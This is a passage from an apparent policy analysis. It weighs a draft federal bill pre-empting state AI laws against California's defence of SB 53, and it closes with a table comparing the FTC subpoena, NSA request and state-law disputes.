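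A bipartisan proposal in Congress complicates this advice. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If the proposal became law, a victory for SB 53 might have little effect, while a defeat on free speech grounds would last long after the three years ended. This is the best argument for California to compromise now. A compromise would also spare small developers some of the cost of complying with different rules in each state, though SB 53 mostly exempts them already.

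The same proposal gives California some protection. A ruling that the First Amendment forbids compulsory disclosure of AI risks would also threaten the federal disclosure rules, so the Justice Department has reason not to push that argument too far. A private company such as xAI would have no such concern. California should therefore defend SB 53 for now, but with only moderate confidence. If Congress seemed about to pass the three-year ban, the state would do better to delay or narrow the case and work to strengthen the federal rules.

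### The three disputes compared

| Dispute | Better course | Confidence | Strongest contrary view | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC subpoenas | Negotiate the scope and comply; decide later whether to contest an order | High for the subpoenas, low for what follows | The inquiry may be retaliation against Anthropic | Proof that the FTC chose its target because of its speech |
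| NSA request | Negotiate written limits and an end date | High | Secret requests may become an unapproved licensing system | A threat, a punishment or a formal order |
| State AI laws | Amend weak provisions, as Colorado did; defend SB 53 | Moderate | Congress may soon make a win worthless, while a constitutional loss would last | A federal ban on state laws that is close to passing |
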